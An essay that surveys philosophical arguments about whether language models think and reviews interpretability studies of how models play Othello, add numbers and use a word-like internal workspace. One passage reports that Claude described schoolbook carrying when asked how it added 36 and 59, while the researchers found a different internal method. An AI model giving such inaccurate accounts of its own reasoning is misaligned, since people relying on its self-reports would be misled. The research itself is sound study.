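In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that challenges the idea that intelligence can be judged purely by behaviour. The machine, known as Blockhead, has a database of every possible exchange, with a sensible reply to each, and it answers a message by finding the matching entry and printing the reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, present it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in typed conversation. Blockhead would pass, but any intelligence in its replies would be that of the people who wrote them.

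Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a reply at Daily Nous, considers this irrelevant. He argues that once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, we can't assume that every such system must be impossibly large. He adds that LLMs prove they needn't be. But LLMs prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

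Correct answers are stronger evidence against pure look-up when the set of possible questions is larger. A system could get a perfect score on three-digit sums by looking up stored answers, but no computer could store the answer to every twenty-digit sum. If a system gets randomly chosen twenty-digit sums right, it must be calculating. Block's argument shows that behaviour can't logically guarantee intelligence, but behaviour can still rule out particular unintelligent explanations.

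Millière and Buckner explain that LLMs aren't literally Blockheads, hypothetical machines that look up every response in a stored table. LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is not in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. More sophisticated sceptics say that LLMs interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases only when these are similar enough to cases from training. Addition shows that "similar" is ambiguous. Almost every twenty-digit sum is new, but every column in it is one of 200 familiar combinations of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Whether a model has gone beyond its training data therefore depends on whether it works with whole sums or with columns.

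### Parrots and meaning

The best-known sceptical description of LLMs is "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced in 2021. They argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Their argument combines a claim about how models produce text with a claim about what the text means to them.

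As a claim about process, "language models only predict tokens" invites what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model can only predict tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. Developers also train models in other ways after that first stage, and we can't infer from a training objective what method a network learned. A model could lower its penalty for wrong predictions about sums either by memorising the answers or by doing column addition. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a similar complaint about people who call LLMs "just autocomplete". The inference is like concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

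The claim about meaning is harder to answer. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because nothing in its training connects the words to the world. One reply is that words can refer to things through a chain of earlier speakers. People can talk about Aristotle while believing mostly false things about him, because they got the name from others who used it for him. LLMs got their words from people too. But on the original version of this theory, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do, and it isn't clear that an LLM can intend anything.

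Another reply is that the meaning of a concept comes from its relations to other concepts. "Justice", for example, has no object to point at. The theory fits numbers particularly well, since nobody has ever seen the number 84, and much of what we know about it is how it relates to 83, 42 and other numbers. A critic can answer that children also learn numbers by counting apples. In Block's version of the theory, the relations also had to connect perception to action, which a text-only model has no straightforward way of doing.

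### Command of language and thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to separate fluency from other abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the fact that "a beautiful five days in New York" is English although "a days" isn't. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. When a model writes "The sum of 46 and 38 is 74", its English is correct but its addition leaves out the carry.

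The distinction comes from research on the brain. The areas that respond when people read or produce sentences don't respond when they do arithmetic. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still solve arithmetic problems. So inferring good thinking from good language is a fallacy. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, because a model that reasons badly may still be an excellent model of language.

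"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" concluded that LLMs up to GPT-4 were nearly as good as people at formal competence in English but patchy at functional competence, which often depended on special training or outside tools. Developers have since trained models much more directly to reason, so the conclusion about functional competence is out of date. The distinction is still useful, because a model's fluent explanation of how to carry digits in addition is only weak evidence that it can do so. But the separation of the two abilities in the human brain doesn't show that a network must keep them apart to have both.

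### What a functionalist looks for

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states, regardless of what it is made of. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes a similar assumption behind research on octopuses, bees and even slime moulds: very differently built systems can have cognition if their parts are suitably arranged.

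In column addition, such as 46 + 38, a state plays the role of a carry if it occurs when a column reaches ten or more and causes one to be added to the next column. A pencil mark, activity in a brain or a pattern in a model's activations could each play this role. A table of sums gives the same answers as a column adder but has no state that plays this role, so functionalists can agree with Block that behaviour isn't enough.

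Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a state inside a model represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the model must use the information. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong, which requires some standard for what it is supposed to indicate. Suppose a model adds two numbers and answers 74 when the correct sum is 84, and the state that usually marks a carry indicates that there is none. If researchers switch that state and the answer changes to 84, they have good evidence that the model misrepresented the carry.

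A calculator's circuits would also pass this test. A functionalist can accept that a calculator represents a carry without calling it a mind, because believing that 46 and 38 make 84 involves far more than representing a carry. The belief also has to affect what else the system concludes and does. Functionalists can disagree about how many of these connections a system needs.

### Going the whole hog

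Cappelen and Dever defend the boldest version of the view that language models have cognition, and they do not rely on functionalism. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They leave consciousness aside.

Cappelen and Dever begin with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and then add links between mental states. If ChatGPT reliably answers questions about sums, it knows something about arithmetic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They claim only that it is reasonable to infer one state from another unless there is strong evidence against it, not that these links hold by definition.

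Most critics will object to the first step, since they dispute whether ChatGPT understands questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that we recognise other people's minds from what they say and do, without examining their neurons or settling on a theory of mind. They also argue that mistakes don't show the absence of a mind, since children often make things up and give irrelevant answers.

The calculator is a problem here as well, because it reliably gives correct sums and the same link would imply that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a calculator doesn't understand questions, discuss its mistakes or plan a weekend in Paris. But that answer depends largely on the breadth of a model's abilities, so its correct sums would be weak evidence by themselves.

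Their claim that the answers don't depend on ChatGPT's inner workings is harder to defend. Blockhead, which looks up its replies in a giant table, would produce all the same observations. If finding such a table inside ChatGPT would be enough reason to stop inferring that it has beliefs, then the inner workings do matter. If it wouldn't, then Blockhead has beliefs too, which most people will find harder to accept than the claim that ChatGPT lacks them.

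### The comment in *Nature* and its critics

Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have general intelligence, not that they have a full set of mental states. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their view, general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each, but not perfection or a human-like design. They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They say the best LLMs have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third. In one Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

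Chen and colleagues also think critics demand more of machines than of people. They argue that lack of movement shouldn't count against a model, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another reader who replied at Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet treat it as human-centred bias when critics count tasks that involve a body.

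Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we know LLMs work by statistically optimised token prediction. In his view, this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept that a system has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

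That standard is too strict. People would still be intelligent even if neuroscience fully explained their behaviour. And saying that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why it answers 84 instead of 74, just as saying that neurons fire doesn't explain how a child does the sum.

Maudlin's version of the objection is better. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that something is fruit, unless we know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Likewise, intelligence is the obvious explanation when a person without a phone solves a hard problem, but when a model solves one, we also have to consider that its training text may have contained the answer. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from models, such as success on problems that are certainly new, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be strong enough.

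### Which disagreements are about facts?

Chen et al. and Krakauer et al. both use a calculator to show that skill at arithmetic isn't general intelligence. They disagree over whether LLMs resemble a mathematician or a very large collection of calculators, and much of that is a question of fact. Researchers could test whether a model uses the same mechanism for carrying when it adds in base 10, in base 9, and in hours and minutes. If disabling one mechanism impaired all three, that would favour the comparison to a mathematician, whereas a separate mechanism for each would favour the comparison to calculators.

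Other disagreements would remain after any discovery of this kind. Even if a model had one such mechanism and could adapt it correctly after a single sentence of explanation, Vannacci could still say that the mechanism explains everything. Someone who thinks that meaning requires contact with the world could still deny that the model understands "84", and Krakauer and colleagues could still object to how much energy the model uses. They would be disagreeing about what "intelligence" and "understanding" should mean, and could all expect the model to give the same answer to every sum.

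*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that people in this debate usually argue about particular mental capacities and seldom accept or reject mentality in LLMs across the board. This makes the factual question easier to handle, because if cognition is a set of processes, we can ask about each one separately. For example, a model could represent a carried digit and use it to work out a sum without having any goals or wanting the answer to be right.

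## What do models' internal processes show?

To find out whether a model represents a carried digit, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They use probes to find out what information the activations contain, and interventions, which change the activations as the model runs, to find out which of that information the model uses.

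With these tools, researchers have found both general structure and loose collections of partial rules, sometimes in the same kind of model.

### A board inside an Othello model

Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues used both tools in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello, where players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The model received only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. After training, it almost never predicted an illegal move.

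The researchers then trained probes to read the state of all 64 squares from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural networks were wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. A powerful probe might compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe read a chosen disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work well if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

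This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict the next token can build and use a model of what the tokens describe. But Othello-GPT had only Othello to learn. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 blog post, also argued that the network works out the board from many narrow rules about particular patterns of moves.

### Good predictions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can give accurate directions without a coherent map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. A model trained on random routes had a better map,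 so the map's flaws were partly due to the training data.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues introduced a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They repeatedly fit a trained model to small artificial datasets that are consistent with a supposed world model, then study how the trained model extrapolates. If it has learned the world's structure, its extrapolations should be consistent with that structure.

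One of their transformers predicted the orbits of planets accurately. They then finetuned it to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's law is

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the model's predictions was not Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The model had evidently learned to continue orbits without learning one law that explained them all.

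The orbit model didn't need the force law to predict orbits, however, since Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before anyone knew how to calculate the force. The test also measures what a model learns readily from new training, which may not include everything it already represents. Like Othello-GPT, the taxi and orbit models were small and each trained on one task, so their failures don't show that a large general model lacks a coherent map.

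### Symbols for an abstract rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that large general models use an abstract method, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B sequences of arbitrary tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the correct next token is "ks". With two examples in the prompt, the model was right 95% of the time, although such combinations are unlikely to appear in its training text.

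Yang and colleagues proposed that a language model predicts the next token in a pattern of As and Bs in three steps. Attention heads in early layers replace each token with its role, A or B. Heads in intermediate layers predict the next role, and heads in later layers look up which token has that role in the current sequence.

To test this, they wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. "Iac" comes last in both "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac", but it repeats the first item in one and the second in the other. They copied activations from one prompt to the other and measured how far the answer moved towards the one the other rule would give. If $D$ is the model's raw score for that answer minus its raw score for the original one, the effect is

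$$s=D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}$$

The largest effects at a single layer and position were about 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the new answer against the old one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. This is a clear influence but may not be enough to change the answer. Disabling heads gave stronger evidence. As the researchers disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, it took almost all of them to produce the same drop.

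The three kinds of heads appeared in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested, but not reliably in GPT-2, which did badly on the task. The same three steps appeared in letter-string problems and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, but different kinds of verbal analogy often relied on different heads. The models seem to have several similarly organised mechanisms for analogy rather than a single general one.

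These "symbols" are also less abstract than those in a computer program, because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular tokens. But a decoder trained on one set of tokens identified the rule in sequences of entirely different tokens more than 98% of the time, so part of the representation is abstract. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models follow symbolic rules exactly or only approximate them, and note that people's reasoning also depends on content.

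### Why some models learn the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They swapped the internal representations of the two roles and counted how often the model gave the answer that fitted the other rule. A high rate means that the model uses an abstract representation of the role.

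| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | about 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens | close to 100% |

Models trained on more varied data were more likely to develop the mechanism. But the models with 100 tokens and two rules also solved new problems, even though their flip rate was only 5%, so solving new problems is weak evidence of a symbolic method. When each of the 100 tokens had only one role in training and the researchers then reversed the roles, the models failed, though models with a larger vocabulary passed.

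The architecture made little difference, as transformers with various features removed and even simple networks without attention gave similar results. Li and Webb's standard models had the same settings as GPT-2 Small, which had done badly in Yang's tests after ordinary training on text. A network of that size can evidently learn the mechanism if its training data requires it.

A model with a low flip rate may still have the rule, but represent it in a form that this swap doesn't affect. The small models used a different method from the large ones for the last steps, so they are an imperfect guide to what happens in an LLM.

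### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The strongest evidence that models rely on a patchwork of simple rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined several general models, including Llama 3 8B, and found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180. Each neuron made every answer that fitted its pattern more likely, and the right answer became the most likely because it fitted many patterns at once. Switching off the neurons for one pattern mostly reduced accuracy on the problems to which that pattern applied.

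Kantamneni and Tegmark described similar models differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). On their account, a model represents a number partly as angles on circles of different sizes. On a circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A model that adds angles this way doesn't need a hundred separate facts about last digits. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be part of this method, so what looks like patchwork in single neurons may be more orderly at a higher level.

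In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced part of the network with components that are easier to interpret, called features, and followed which features influenced the answer. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other determined from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

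Claude uses the estimate to choose between 85 and 95, so it doesn't need a separate state that means "carry one", as it would in column addition. The features for adding last digits were also active in quite different texts, such as citations where the year follows from a journal's volume number, so the method isn't a table of memorised sums either.

The replacement imitates Claude imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Studying a two-digit sum also reveals little about how a model adds twenty-digit numbers, because it can't get those answers from one rough estimate and a last digit.

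When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers saw a different one inside the model. Claude was not necessarily lying. It learned to explain sums from text written by people, but Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training. Nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the strategy. The question is also ambiguous, because it can be a request for a method that the listener can follow.

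### A workspace made of words

The best evidence that models' reports sometimes depend on their internal states comes from a study of whether Claude has something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that we don't notice our brain adjusting our posture, but can describe a plan to go shopping. "Accessible" here means only that we can use the information, for example to report it or reason with it.

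Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for these functions mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

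where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions in a thousand prompts. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in one layer affects the last layer in general. Multiplying an internal vector by it and converting the result to words in the usual way gives a ranked list.

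For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer to 70% of 50 such questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to work out the animal first and then the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8".

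A model can also use the same representation for several purposes. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked least well for numbers, possibly because the lens has directions only for single tokens, which may not match how the model represents numbers.

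### What the workspace is for

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model depends on these word-like representations for only some tasks. In one experiment, they replaced Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. Its answers then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in every version of the task, so its presence alone didn't show that the model was using it.

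They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across many layers. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required an intermediate step the model didn't write down, but MMLU scores barely changed. Wei and colleagues had reported an emergent ability on MMLU, so even an emergent ability may need little of this workspace. Accuracy on grade-school word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

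The workspace seems small. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. The older words are still in the context, so this limit is not a counterpart to the four chunks of human working memory. With a list of animals, the lens also showed animals that the model had not read yet, so the lens was picking up the category rather than a memory of the list.

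Some reports do depend on this workspace. After the researchers inserted "lightning" into the activations and told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, it often reported lightning. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay workspace contents cut such reports from 54% to 9%. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right length although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, the number did appear, and changing it altered the model's answer but not the line breaks. Claude may likewise use its two addition paths without being able to report them. That would explain why it described carrying, but it is only a guess.

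Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the result about verbal report is partly built into the method, because the lens picks out representations by their effect on words. The results on reasoning are more convincing because the definition does not guarantee them. The researchers also say that the resemblance to the brain is mainly functional. A transformer has no recurrent loops within a forward pass, and they did not find separate specialised processors competing for entry.

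Another concern is that Anthropic studied its own models. It invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing during their discussions with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny is useful, but it does not replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments.

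### Which criteria for cognition do the findings meet?

The findings come closest to meeting Millière and Buckner's criteria for representation. The internal states for a disc in Othello-GPT and for "spider" in Claude both carry information that the model uses. The swaps also show how an error would affect the output, since a model with "ant" in place of "spider" gives the wrong number of legs. Functionalists who also require a state to interact with many others will find some support in the "France" experiment, although most swaps failed at normal strength.

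The evidence that models meet Krakauer and colleagues' conditions for emergence is more mixed. Roles that work for any token, and angles that work for any number, are compact representations built from a few reusable parts. Li and Webb also found that some small models abruptly switched to the symbolic method after long training, which resembles the rapid reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues describe. But the taxi models' map failed after a few road closures, and Claude's method for short sums doesn't obviously extend to long ones. None of these experiments tested whether a model uses the same mechanism for carrying in different number systems, so we don't yet know whether models are more like a mathematician or a collection of calculators.

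Krakauer and colleagues also wanted evidence that an explanation can reorganise a model's internal activity. Instructions change what is in Claude's workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. But the instruction activated a concept the model already had, rather than giving it a new way to organise a problem.

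These findings don't settle whether a model's words refer to anything for the model itself, or whether it has goals of its own. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Removing the strongest workspace contents made Claude describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the change is evidence of how the model writes about anyone's experience.
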